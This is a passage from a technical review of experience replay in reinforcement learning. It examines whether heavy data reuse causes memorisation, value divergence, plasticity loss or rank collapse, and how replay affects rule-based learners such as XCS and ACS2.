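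A different test in the same study fits an overfitting explanation better. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each Q-function its own buffer, half the usual size, and stored each new transition in only one of them, so each function trained on half as many distinct transitions and drew each one twice as often. Performance fell substantially when the two functions used separate networks, perhaps because each network had to generalise from less data. The drop was only slight when they shared their hidden layers, which still learned from all the data. The researchers measured scores and overestimation in these tests, so memorisation remains an inference.

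The best ratio can also depend on the game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) compares ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four Atari games, with the algorithm and all other settings fixed. In Alien and Amidar, a ratio of 4 gave better results than lower ratios. Results in Bank Heist kept improving as the ratio rose, possibly because extra updates strengthen a weak signal when rewards are sparse. In Breakout, a low ratio worked best.

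The researchers also measured what they call the spike ratio, which is a layer's largest weight divided by the 99th percentile of its weights, ignoring signs. If the largest weight is 3 and 99% of the weights are below 0.5, the spike ratio is 6. The spike ratio rose with the replay ratio, which means that a few weights had grown much larger than the rest. This happened especially in the layers after the image-processing part of the network.

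Their algorithm resets a layer when its spike ratio gets too high, but it checks only periodically. They suggest that a network with a very high replay ratio may overfit recent data between checks. This is nearly the opposite of the primacy bias, in which the network overfits its earliest data. Neither the scores nor the spike ratio can show whether a network has learned the relevant features or memorised its states, since it can have a few very large weights in either case. The researchers also tested agents on unseen Procgen levels, but they compared replay ratios only on the four Atari games.

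### What happens when the buffer shrinks

Once a buffer is full, its size affects the variety of the stored data but not how many times each transition is sampled on average. If variety protects against overfitting, agents with small buffers should do worse.

Returns alone don't reliably show whether reuse causes overfitting, because buffer size also affects how soon new experience influences learning. If a learner draws one transition per step, a new one has a 63% chance of being used within 1,000 steps in a buffer of 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance in a buffer of a million. Zhang and Sutton found that larger buffers generally slowed learning in a grid world for agents with a table of values. Once they added the newest transition to every batch, these agents learned at similar speeds with any buffer size. A table does not generalise between states, so a loss of generalisation could not have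 caused the earlier differences.

Panahi and colleagues shrank the buffer much further in a 2026 study of a simulated pinball game and 12 Atari games. In pinball, they cut it from 10,000 transitions to 1,000 or 500, and ordinary small buffers did worse than the large one. In the Atari games, they cut it from a million to 100,000 or 20,000. The smallest ordinary buffer again did worse overall, although in some games a small buffer beat a large one.

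Endpoint Replay keeps a small buffer of recent transitions and compresses older experience into links of ten steps. Each link stores a starting state and action, the discounted sum of the next ten rewards, and the state and action reached at the end, where the next link begins. With 100,000 stored items, it matched or beat the million-transition buffer in seven of the 12 Atari games and did slightly worse in the other five. With 20,000, it did at least as well in five games but fell a little short overall. Much of the large buffer's contents was therefore redundant, at least for scoring well in these games.

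A controlled experiment shows why the choice of stored data matters. The researchers recorded 1,000 pinball transitions from a trained agent and trained two learners on all of them for 1,000 updates. They then cut the data to about 100 items and continued for another 7,000 updates. One learner kept every tenth transition, while the other kept links that each spanned ten steps. Both bootstrapped from the same states, so the researchers could compare the learners' estimates at those states with the returns the agent had received.

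The learner with links learned accurate values. The estimates of the learner with isolated transitions diverged, even though it stored about as many items and made the same number of updates. However, the links contained more information, because they included the rewards from all 1,000 steps. Panahi and colleagues attribute the divergence to bootstrapping from states that no longer appeared as the starting point of any stored transition. No update corrected the values of those states directly, but updates on other states still shifted them, often towards the values of their neighbours.

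The experiment measured errors in value directly, and its results suggest that they arose because the network shares parameters between states, which is almost the opposite of memorisation. This sharing allowed the value estimates to drift, whereas a table would have left them unchanged after the first 1,000 updates.

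## Other explanations for failure under heavy reuse

In the pinball experiment, values diverged at states where no stored transition could correct them. Values can also diverge for actions the agent has never tried, and this may account for much of the damage that researchers first attributed to overfitting. Failure may also occur because the network loses plasticity, meaning its ability to fit new targets, or because of rank collapse, in which its internal features become so alike that it can no longer distinguish states.

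### How the value of an untried action can run away

The target for a stored transition uses the estimated value of the action that looks best in the next state, but the buffer often contains no transition in which the agent took that action there. The network then generalises this estimate entirely from other states and actions, and no update compares it with a real outcome.

The overestimate that comes from taking a maximum over noisy values grows with the number of actions. In the earlier example it averaged 0.25 with two actions, and with ten it would be almost 0.5. In continuous control, the actor learns to output the action with the highest estimate. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) compares this training to an adversarial search for overestimated values. Trying an overrated action would expose the error, but at a high replay ratio the agent makes many updates before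 it tries one.

How far the error grows depends on how closely the network ties the two estimates together. Suppose a transition has reward r, and generalisation keeps the estimate for the best action in the next state at k times Q(s,a). Each time the learner fits the target, the estimate changes as follows:

new Q(s,a) = r + γ · k · Q(s,a)

If γk is below 1, the estimate settles at r/(1 − γk). *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* derives this limit for k = 1, the case where a rewarded action looks equally good in the similar state that follows. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the estimate then rises to 10, even if the next state is worth nothing and the correct value is 1. If k is 1.2 instead, γk is 1.08 and overestimation becomes value divergence, where the estimate grows without limit. Starting from zero, it passes 27,000 after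 100 rounds.

Overestimates can often be recognised by their size alone. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, no true value can exceed 100. In *Topological Experience Replay*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2022) raised the replay ratio of several Q-learning agents from 0.25 to 1 and 2 in grid-world tasks. The average estimate rose well above the largest return the tasks allowed, and scores did not consistently improve.

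### Divergence during heavy priming

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, looked for divergence by repeating the heavy priming test of Nikishin and colleagues, which had suggested the primacy bias. Their SAC agent, which had to spin an object with a simulated finger, collected 1,000 random transitions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally. Longer priming delayed learning but did not always prevent it.

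During priming, the average value estimate for the stored states and actions started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. Hussing and colleagues argue that an agent that had merely overfitted the early data would have correct values for that data. This argument has a gap, because a network can perfectly fit a bootstrapped target that is wrong. But they also trained agents normally on a humanoid running task at a ratio of 32, and the critic's training loss became very large whenever the values diverged, so those networks were failing to fit even their stored transitions. The divergence also began at arbitrary points in training, which is hard to explain by too much training on early data.

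The researchers tested whether untried actions caused the divergence by adding a penalty during priming that kept the actor's actions close to those in the buffer. The values still diverged, but much less.

The optimiser seems to amplify the problem. These agents use Adam, which scales each step by a running average of past squared gradients. Using ordinary gradient descent plus momentum during priming instead, which lacks this scaling, almost eliminated the divergence. RMSProp, which has the scaling but no momentum, made it worse. This evidence is preliminary. The networks used a smoother activation function than usual, and with the usual one, ordinary gradient descent made the actor diverge instead.

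### Normalising the features

Weight decay and dropout reduced the divergence only partly, so Hussing and colleagues changed the critic's architecture. A critic's last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, f, which are its features for a state and action. The value is the sum of these features weighted by the output weights w. The researchers divided the features by their overall length first:

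Q(s,a) = w · f / ‖f‖

The scaled features always have length 1, so no value estimate can be larger than the length of the output weight vector w. If that length is 50, no action can be estimated to be worth more than 50, whether or not the agent has ever tried it. The output weights can still grow as the agent improves, but the earlier layers can no longer inflate the estimates.

With this change, values stayed at a sensible level through 100,000 priming updates, and the agent began to learn immediately afterwards. On a standard set of control tasks, normalised agents that made 8 updates per step performed about as well on average as ordinary agents that made 32 and relied on resets. The gain was clearest on tasks with a simulated dog, which has many joints to control. Ordinary SAC did no better than a random policy on these tasks, even with resets, while the normalised version performed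 very well with a single update per step. Divergence therefore doesn't require heavy reuse. Hussing and colleagues suspect that it is most likely where early rewards are small and uninformative.

Even with normalisation, performance fell slightly when the ratio rose from 8 to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of that drop. Resetting the critic as well improved performance further, and the normalised agent with both resets had the best average score of all. In one hopping task, part of the remaining problem was that value estimates were too low. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation, but the normalised agent did better on that task with only one critic.

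### Locating the error at untried actions

Ordinary held-out tests can miss this kind of error. They use transitions that the agent set aside during collection, so the actions come from the same mixture of old policies as the training data. Training targets, however, depend on the actions the current policy would choose.

Voelcker and colleagues measured both errors on the simulated dog's walking task. They kept about 5% of transitions out of training and computed the critic's error on them. They also reset the simulator to each held-out state, took an action chosen by the current policy, and computed the error on the resulting transition. At one update per step, the critic's error was higher on the held-out transitions than on the training data, and higher still for the current policy's actions. Overestimation also grew as the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 and 16. These problems occurred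 even though the agent already used two common precautions, a regularised architecture and the lower of two critics' estimates.

The researchers call the error at the policy's own actions "misgeneralisation" rather than overfitting, because overfitting normally means doing badly on new data from the same distribution. Their remedy, MAD-TD, trains a model of the environment alongside the agent and replaces 5% of each batch with generated transitions, which supply some of the missing data. Each generated transition starts from a stored state, but the action comes from the current policy, and the model predicts the reward and the next state.

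This small share closed the gap between the two kinds of held-out error and removed the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, agents without generated data stagnated or got worse as the replay ratio rose, whereas with it they improved or held steady. When the generated transitions used random actions instead, performance fell almost to the level of agents with no generated data. The critic therefore needed correction at the particular actions its targets relied on, and extra variety did not help. (The model may also be less accurate for random actions, which would weaken the comparison.)

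The generated data also made resets almost unnecessary. Voelcker and colleagues found no strong evidence of a primacy bias or loss of plasticity in these tasks once they corrected the values. For comparison, they used BRO, a control agent that combines large critics with layer normalisation to tolerate high replay ratios (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*). BRO still could not perform reliably without resets.

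MAD-TD is limited because it depends on learning a good model and its generated transitions start only from states that older policies visited. Even with corrected values, extra updates brought little benefit except in the hardest dog task, so removing the harm of heavy reuse does not guarantee that the agent can learn much more from the same data.

### Loss of plasticity and rank collapse

The other two explanations do not require wrong values. A network that has lost plasticity may be unable to fit correct targets even with good data. Dormant units can cause this. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that input is negative for every state, the unit's incoming weights receive no gradient, so training does not adjust them. A network with many dormant units has fewer working units to fit new targets.

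Rank collapse affects the features that remain active. Suppose a critic has two features, which equal (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) in three states. With any output weights, the critic's value estimates for these states will be in the ratio 1:2:3. It cannot estimate values of 1, 5 and 2 without changes to its hidden layers. The three feature vectors lie along one direction, so their rank is 1. In practice, researchers estimate an effective rank, which ignores directions that contribute very little.

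This feature rank differs from the update rank of Lyle and colleagues, where a high number suggests memorisation. When feature rank is low, the network cannot vary the values of different states independently through its output weights. Extreme rank collapse therefore resembles an over-general rule more than a list of memorised states.

In three runs with 75,000 priming updates, Hussing and colleagues found that the effective rank fell as the value estimates diverged. Some agents regained rank when they collected new data that contradicted their estimates. But agents whose rank had fallen too far struggled to keep learning, possibly because their policies no longer produced varied data. Because rank collapse and divergence occurred together, these runs cannot show whether rank collapse does harm without divergence.

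### Separating rank collapse from value growth

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied the two problems separately in 612 training runs, at least 67 of which repeated or continued others. They trained five simulated robots to move, at replay ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Most runs used SAC, and the rest used TD3, a similar actor-critic algorithm. As a stress test, they gave the networks hidden layers of 2,048 units, eight times the standard width, and trained them with batches of 2,048 and no normalisation.

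An automatic guard stopped a run if the critic's loss exceeded 10^8 or the average size of its values exceeded 10^6. Failure in this study means being stopped by the guard, not a fall in return. The table shows how many SAC runs the guard stopped within 30,000 steps, out of the total in each group.

| Task | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 |
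| Walker2d | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Ant | 0 of 6 | 0 of 32 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Hopper | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Humanoid | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Dormant units do not explain this pattern. In Walker2d, about 82% of the critic's units were dormant at every ratio, yet the guard stopped no runs at a ratio of 2 and all of them at 8 and 16.

The evidence that agents can keep improving after rank collapse comes from HalfCheetah. At a ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, and the effective rank had fallen by about two thirds. The values stayed around 100, and the median return rose from about 25 between steps 20,000 and 30,000 to 425 at step 60,000. "Recoverable" in the title refers to this improvement in return, not to a recovery in rank. Most of the fall in rank came at the very start of learning, when the network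 replaced its random initial features, so the network may not have lost anything useful.

Although the collapsed critics could still learn, collapse may have harmed performance. In six pairs of HalfCheetah runs, the researchers compared critics reset every 8,000 steps with critics left alone. By step 60,000, the agents with reset critics were ahead in all six pairs, with a median return of 1,229 against 506.

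### Early growth as a warning

At a ratio of 4, otherwise identical runs had different outcomes. Within 80,000 steps, the guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs. Bu and colleagues tested whether they could predict early which runs it would stop first. For each run, they fitted a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of the average value size between steps 5,000 and 15,000. A slope of 0.16 per thousand steps means the values grew about 40-fold over those 10,000 steps.

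Among pairs of runs where it was known which reached the guard's limit first, it was the run whose values grew faster early on in 78% of cases on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, compared with 50% for guessing. At step 15,000, values in the runs that the guard later stopped were still far below the limit, and had to grow by a median factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant to reach it. The share of dormant units predicted the stops no better than chance.

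The fall in rank after learning had begun, as opposed to the initial one, predicted the stops about as well as value growth did on Walker2d and almost as well on Ant. HalfCheetah critics showed little of this later fall. The study therefore distinguishes divergence as an explanation from dormant units and the initial fall in rank, but not from the later fall.

Growing values sometimes recover, so the claim that they cannot also needs qualifying. When the researchers continued four Ant runs that the guard had not stopped, the values peaked at between 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold. Growth was also a poor guide to performance. On Walker2d, it was nearly unrelated to an agent's best return, and no Ant run at a ratio of 4 recorded a positive return within 80,000 steps. For TD3, early growth predicted the guard's stops no better than chance.

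Bu and colleagues ran 32 pairs of Walker2d agents at a ratio of 4, with layer normalisation in the critic of only one agent in each pair. Layer normalisation rescales a hidden layer's outputs for each input so that they have a standard mean and spread. The guard stopped 17 of the agents without it and none of the agents with it. Values grew more slowly with normalisation in 31 of the 32 pairs. The typical share of dormant units fell from 83% to zero, and the later loss of rank was smaller. Because all of these changed together, the comparison cannot show which one mattered.

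The normalised agents were more stable but had lower returns. In the 15 pairs where neither agent was stopped, their median return was 85, compared with 252 for the ordinary agents. This result counts against using value size as a measure of how well an agent is learning.

Large networks and batches seem to have caused much of the instability. At a ratio of 16, the guard stopped none of 24 Walker2d runs with standard networks and batches of 256 over 40,000 steps. That comparison changed network width and batch size together, so it does not separate their effects.

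### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions for five measurements. A reset agent keeps collecting data, whereas the fresh network in the last column trains only on the failed agent's buffer.

| Explanation | Training error | Held-out error | Value size | Reset | Fresh network, same buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Low | High, even for actions like those in the buffer | Usually within the possible range | Helps if the buffer has become larger and more varied | Memorises again if the buffer is small |
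| Value divergence | Can become very high | Highest at actions the current policy prefers but has not tried | Far above any possible return | Helps until the values diverge again | Diverges again if the buffer lacks the actions the new policy prefers |
| Loss of plasticity | High on new targets | High, because the network cannot fit the targets | Often within the possible range, but slow to change | Helps quickly | Fits targets that the old network could not |
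| Rank collapse | High if states with similar features need different values | High for the same reason | Can stay within the possible range | Restores varied features, perhaps temporarily | Starts with varied features but may collapse again |

These predictions follow from the mechanisms, and real agents can have several problems at once. The last column is the least tested. The fresh-network experiment by Nikishin and colleagues came closest to testing it, but the new agent's success fits all four explanations, since a large and varied buffer also makes memorisation and divergence less likely. A more revealing test would give a fresh network only the small buffer from early in training, with no new data. If lost plasticity were the only problem, the fresh network should do about as well as the data allow. If the problem were memorisation or divergence, it should fail in the same way as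 the old one.

### Which failures each explanation covers

Divergence is the best-supported explanation for agents that control simulated robots from joint measurements. Normalising the features or correcting the values of untried actions removed most of the damage, even though neither method adds real experience. Divergence is a poor explanation for HalfCheetah, where the values stayed small and resets still helped. Lost plasticity is a better candidate there, although the reset critics also had the advantage of retraining on a fuller buffer. Resetting the actor also continued to help, which suggests a further problem that none of these studies examined closely.

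The case for memorisation is stronger where only the amount of distinct data changed, as in the exactly solvable tasks of Justin Fu and colleagues. The question is still open for agents that learn from images. Voelcker and colleagues caution that their tasks, which have frequent rewards and compact states, may put less strain on a network than the Atari games used in much of the research on plasticity.

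The explanations also overlap, because a wrong value at an untried action is itself a failure to generalise, though it need not be the same failure as memorisation. Suppose an agent has learned that moving left in state 100 is worth 1. A pure memoriser would leave the value of moving left in 110 at its starting level, even though the middle bit is irrelevant. It shares too little between states because it has failed to put a # in place of that bit. A network on the way to divergence might instead raise the value of moving right in 100, which the agent has never tried. This network shares value between the wrong things, in effect putting a # in place of the action.

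Overfitting can still lead to divergence. Repeated updates may fit a lucky reward through an incidental detail, such as the cloud in the earlier example. If the same detail raises the estimate for an untried action in a later state, the maximum is likely to select that action, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. The error can then grow until the values diverge, and the resulting high training error would hide that the problem began with memorised noise.

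## Rule learners that represent wildcards explicitly

Some rule learners use explicit wildcards to mark the features they ignore, which makes those features easier to identify than in a neural network. This makes it easier to see how replay affects generalisation, although researchers have tested these learners mostly on small problems.

### The G algorithm

*Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (Chapman and Kaelbling, 1991) proposed an early example, the G algorithm, with which an agent learns which situations it can treat alike. G begins with a wildcard (#) in every position, so all states share one set of values. It removes a wildcard only when the data show that the bit in that position makes a difference.

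To test whether an ignored bit matters, G sorts the values it has observed into two sets, one from steps where the bit was 1 and one from steps where it was 0. It then applies a t test, which compares the difference between the two sets' averages with the difference that chance alone would usually produce. If the observed difference is large enough to pass the test, G splits the group of states by that bit and repeats the process within each new group.

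Suppose an action is worth 1 in states that match 1#0 and 0 in all others, and the eight states appear equally often in G's data. The average value is 0.5 when the first bit is 1 and 0 when it is 0. With 100 samples on each side, the test statistic is 0.5/√(0.25/100) = 10, which is far beyond chance. The middle bit makes no difference to the average, which is 0.25 either way. G might therefore split ### into 0## and 1##, though splitting on the third bit would work equally well. Within 1##, the third bit separates values of 1 from values of 0, so G splits again. It doesn't split 0##, where all values are the same. The final groups are 0##, 1#0 and 1#1, none of which depends on the middle bit. With too little data, G would have stopped splitting earlier and ignored bits that affect the value, which is the opposite of memorising.

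G discards its old statistics as it learns, because bootstrapping makes them out of date. At the railway junction in the earlier example, the position of the points determines whether the train reaches the cargo depot or the empty one. While G gives both depots the same value, the target for going is the same whichever way the points are set, so the third bit looks irrelevant. Once G separates the depots, the targets become 9 and 0, and the old samples would blur this difference. But discarding them wastes experience, which a replay buffer could avoid by recomputing the targets from the stored transitions.

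The t test has to be strict. If a state contains ten irrelevant bits, at least one would pass by chance about 40% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, and G runs the test repeatedly.

Chapman and Kaelbling compared G with neural networks trained by backpropagation. On one task, G reliably found the optimal policy, while the networks never did in runs covering many combinations of settings. Chapman and Kaelbling also examined an earlier success with such a network and concluded that the task had been easy because it was linear, meaning that each input contributed to the answer separately.

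The comparison predates DQN's target networks and large replay buffers. G also tests one bit at a time, so it can miss bits that matter only in combination. If an action's reward is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the value of either bit, so G has no basis for splitting on either. The multiplexer is a milder case because its data bits affect the average answer, although its address bits don't. G could split on the data bits first and find the address bits afterwards, but this would create extra groups.

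G's other weakness is that slowly changing noise can make an irrelevant bit look relevant. A t test assumes that the samples are independent, but value estimates usually drift during training. Suppose the targets average 2 in the first 5,000 steps and 4 in the next 5,000, and an irrelevant bit happens to be 0 throughout the first period and 1 throughout the second. G would find a large difference between the targets for the bit's two values and split on the bit.

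### Adding detail as evidence accumulates

Later methods also went from coarse to fine but discarded less information. *Dynamic Choice of State Abstraction in Q-Learning* (Tamassia, Zambetta and colleagues, 2016) describes several by McCallum that store the agent's raw history. When one of these methods begins to distinguish more situations, it can use that history to calculate their values. Another keeps a tree and adds a branch when a statistical test indicates that two sets of samples come from different distributions.

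Tamassia and colleagues' algorithm keeps a full table of Q-values and a list of abstractions, which a person supplies, ordered from detailed to coarse. Before each action, it looks for the most detailed abstraction in which one action's confidence interval lies entirely above every other action's. Early in training, only coarse abstractions pass this test, and detailed ones take over as data accumulate. The agent can also explore by deliberately trying actions whose wide intervals prevent it from using a more detailed abstraction. In Pac-Man, the algorithm did significantly better than ordinary Q-learning during training and no worse in the long run.

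In this algorithm, merged states affect only the choice of action. The targets still come from the full table, so a grouping that is too coarse cannot put a wrong value directly into them. But the confidence intervals are computed from every past target, including those from early in training when the estimates were poor. G avoids this problem by discarding old statistics.

### XCS and the pressure to generalise

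XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, is the most thoroughly studied learning classifier system. It keeps a population of rules that may overlap, whereas G divides the states into separate groups. Each rule has a condition, an action, a prediction of the payoff and a running estimate of the prediction's typical error. In each state, XCS finds the matching rules and averages their predictions for each action, giving fitter rules more weight. It usually takes the action with the highest average. In tasks with several steps, its targets have the same form as those of Q-learning, so XCS bootstraps too.

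A rule's fitness depends on the accuracy of its prediction and not on the size of the payoff. If ε is the rule's average error and ε₀ is the error that XCS tolerates, then

accuracy = 1 if ε < ε₀
accuracy = α(ε/ε₀)^(−ν) otherwise

XCS compares each rule's accuracy with that of the other rules that matched and proposed the same action. With typical settings of ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, a rule with an error of 9 has an accuracy of 1, and one with an error of 20 has an accuracy of 0.003.

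A genetic algorithm creates new rules by copying fit ones and randomly altering the copies. It picks the parents from the rules that matched a state and proposed the action taken there, but it deletes rules from the whole population. A rule with the condition 1#0 matches twice as many states as one with 100. If both are accurate, the general rule gets about twice as many chances to reproduce and tends to take over. A rule with the condition ### would match even more often, but its errors would leave it with almost no fitness. XCS is therefore meant to settle on the most general rules that are still accurate. An accurate general rule can also absorb narrower ones, which is called subsumption.

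Unlike ordinary neural networks, XCS prefers the more general of two equally accurate rules. For example, if the data include 100 but not 110, the rules 100 and 1#0 are equally accurate, so XCS favours 1#0. It would also favour an over-general rule if the data contained no state where that rule was wrong.

### Replay on single-step tasks

In *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay*, Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020) gave XCS a buffer of 50,000 transitions. After 1,000 steps of collecting data, it learned from four randomly drawn transitions per step, whereas ordinary XCS learns once per step, from the newest transition. A transition that passes through a full buffer is therefore used about four times, half as often as in DQN.

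Their version of XCS takes real numbers as inputs and uses intervals instead of the symbols 0, 1 and #. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the equivalent of 1#0 is a rule that accepts 0.5 to 1 for the first input, 0 to 1 for the second and 0 to 0.5 for the third. An interval that covers the whole range acts as a full wildcard, and a narrower one acts as a partial wildcard. A rule's generality is the volume of the region it covers, here 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

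Stein and colleagues first tried three tasks with an immediate reward of 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One was a six-input multiplexer with real numbers in place of bits. Another, called Mario, was to name the colour of a point in a 16-by-16-pixel picture with seven colours. The third was to classify breast tumours from medical data. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions.

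| Task | Version | Reward | Prediction error | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer | No replay | 926 | 147 | 410 |
| Multiplexer | Replay, batches of 4 | 958 | 67 | 281 |
| Mario | No replay | 880 | 189 | 2,760 |
| Mario | Replay, batches of 4 | 945 | 70 | 2,314 |
| Mario | Replay, batches of 8 | 960 | 49 | 2,152 |
| Breast tumours | No replay | 996 | 24 | 3,943 |
| Breast tumours | Replay, batches of 4 | 989 | 16 | 3,714 |

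Replay lowered the error and the number of rules in all three tasks. The small drop in reward on the medical data was statistically significant. Stein and colleagues attribute it to a slow start, which occurred partly because no learning took place in the first 1,000 steps and partly because the genetic algorithm then worked with unreliable fitness estimates.

Replay made the average rule more specific in Mario and more general on the multiplexer. In Mario, the area covered by the average rule shrank from about 2.4 of the picture's 256 pixels to 2.0 with batches of eight. Errors fell sharply, so some of the earlier rules had probably straddled the border between two colours. On the multiplexer, the average rule's volume rose from 0.0008 to 0.0010. This was still far too narrow, since an ideal rule restricts three inputs to half their range and has a volume of 0.125.

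The gains came both from reusing data to improve the predictions and from faster evolution. The genetic algorithm could also run on every replayed transition, which sped up evolution by up to a factor of the batch size. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Replay on multi-step tasks

In single-step tasks, the agent's action doesn't affect which state comes next, so the replay buffer holds a fair sample of states, while in multi-step tasks the agent's actions determine which states it stores. Stein and colleagues tested replay on three multi-step tasks. The first was a chain of 16 states, where the agent gets a large reward for reaching the end and a small immediate reward for turning back. The second was CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The third was Mountain Car with a reward only for reaching the goal. The researchers expected replay to help, especially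 where rewards are rare.

The table shows how many of 30 runs failed to find an acceptable solution. In the last two columns, episodes began in random states.

| Task | No replay | Replay | No replay, random starts | Replay, random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-state chain | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| CartPole | 7 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Mountain Car | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The harm from replay is clearest on the chain, where the average return fell from 139 to 95 and the prediction error rose from 0.14 to 0.23. The number of rules fell from 153 to 93, while their average volume rose from 0.07 to 0.13. Each state takes up about 0.06 of the range, so the average rule went from covering about one state to covering about two. The rules became fewer, broader and less accurate, as one would expect from over-generalisation.

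The other two tasks add little evidence. The difference between nine and seven failures on CartPole could easily be chance, and the returns did not differ significantly. On Mountain Car, XCS failed so often without replay that replay could hardly have increased the failure rate. DQN, which used replay in all three tasks, failed in three of its Mountain Car runs and in none of its runs on the other tasks.

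Stein and colleagues introduced the random starts to test whether uneven data caused the failures. Random starts removed every XCS failure on the chain and on Mountain Car, and on the chain the rules were then about equally broad with and without replay. CartPole became much harder because the controller had to balance the pole from any starting angle and speed. Every run failed, including DQN's, although replay raised the average return of XCS from 14 to 18. The results support the uneven-data explanation, but random starts also sometimes place the agent near the reward, which makes the reward easier to find and could account for part of the improvement.

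### How an over-general rule passes as accurate

Uneven data is a problem for XCS because of how it calculates accuracy. Suppose a rule covers some common states, where its action is worth 1,000, and one rare state, where it is worth 0. If half of the rule's updates come from the rare state, the prediction and the error both settle around 500, and the rule loses almost all its fitness. If only one update in 250 comes from the rare state, the prediction settles near 996 and the average error near 8, which is below the tolerance of 10, so XCS assigns the rule maximum accuracy.

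Uniform replay samples states in proportion to their frequency in the buffer. The learner makes four times as many updates, but the rare state still accounts for one in 250. The estimate of the rule's error settles sooner, and the genetic algorithm can start spreading the rule earlier. Stein and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the failures. They add that random changes tend to make rules made of symbols more specific, a counterweight that rules made of intervals lack.

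Discounting also lets over-general rules count as accurate when rewards are far away. In the chain experiment, γ was 0.9 and the tolerated error was 0.1. If the reward at the end is 1, it is worth 0.35 from ten steps away and 0.21 from fifteen. A rule that gives all the states in this range a single value has an average error of about 0.04, which is within the tolerance. But if the start of the chain is one of those states, moving forward no longer appears to lead to a better state, so the small reward for turning back determines the choice. Jong and Stone's two-step example failed in the same way.

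Stein and colleagues suggest combining replay with methods that detect over-general rules and replace them with narrower ones. These methods generally look for rules that are wrong unusually often, so they also depend on the rare states appearing in the data.

### Opposite errors from the same data

Suppose the true pattern is 1#0 and the buffer holds three states, 100 with a value of 1, and 001 and 011 with a value of 0. The most general rules that fit are 1## and ##0, each of which covers four states and is wrong about two of them. XCS would tend to choose these rules, which have too many wildcards. A neural network dominated by details unique to each state would fit the same three values but leave its estimate for 110 close to zero, like a rule with too few wildcards.

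Replaying the three states more often doesn't bring either learner closer to the correct answer. Storing 101, with its value of 0, would rule out 1##, and storing 000 would rule out ##0. Correcting the network would require adding 110 to the buffer, or enough other states for the shared features to outweigh the private ones. When several answers fit the data, the learner's bias determines which way it errs, and heavy replay reinforces that answer.

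These are only tendencies. XCS kept very narrow rules on the multiplexer, and a network whose values diverge is generalising too much between states. Stein and colleagues expected XCS to cope better than DQN with unrepresentative runs of experience, because each XCS rule learns only about its own region. But DQN did at least as well as XCS in all their multi-step experiments, and they could not fully explain why.

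### Replay for rules that predict the next state

Later work on replay has concentrated on ACS2, an anticipatory classifier system related to XCS. Each of its rules contains a condition, an action and a prediction of the next state, so every transition tests a rule, even when there is no reward. In *Anticipatory Classifier System With Episode-Based Experience Replay*, Smierzchala, Kozlowski and Unold (2023) were interested in these systems because people can interpret their rules, whereas a deep Q-network is a black box.

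The most recent results are more favourable to replay than those for XCS. In *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay*, Unold and Franczyk (2026) tested ACS2 in a nine-by-nine maze where the agent sees only the eight cells around it. They measured its knowledge as the percentage of possible transitions that at least one reliable rule predicts correctly. In 2,000 training episodes, ACS2 without replay never exceeded 85%. With two replayed transitions per step, it passed 95% after 1,109 episodes and reached 97%. With eight, it passed 95% after 239 episodes and reached 99.95%.

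Replaying eight transitions per step also reduced the number of unreliable rules, on average, from about 93 of 415 without replay to fewer than one of 382. It shortened the agent's route to the goal slightly, from 5.6 steps to 5.2, but training took nearly eight times as long.

Several differences from the XCS experiment could explain the better outcome. When an ACS2 rule covers too many states, the error is visible as soon as the next state differs from the rule's prediction, so it doesn't have to be detected through bootstrapped values. The agent also chose half its training actions at random, which spreads its experience more evenly. Most importantly, Unold and Franczyk switched off the genetic step that makes rules more general, which removed much of the pressure towards general rules that replay seems to have amplified in XCS.

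Moderate replay also helped on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes. In 500 test episodes, the agent reached the goal 46 times without replay, 63 times with ten replayed transitions per step, and 52 times with fifteen. The decline at fifteen may be noise, since Unold and Franczyk report no full statistical tests.

Unold and Franczyk also tried hindsight replay, which stores failed episodes again as if the agent had been aiming for a state it did reach. In the maze this was slower than plain replay, and the number of rules peaked at between 3,100 and 4,000, compared with about 500. On FrozenLake the agent reached the goal only 30 to 36 times, fewer than without replay. They suspect that states reached by slipping became goals, which taught the system false links between actions and results.

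Another possible reason for the growth in the number of rules is that the system learned the same move separately for different goals. Hindsight replay adds the goal to the description of each state, but the goal does not affect where a step leads in the maze, so it should be a wildcard in every rule that predicts a move. The population was six to eight times as large, which suggests that many rules specified the goal anyway.

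## How memorised values make policies fail in new states

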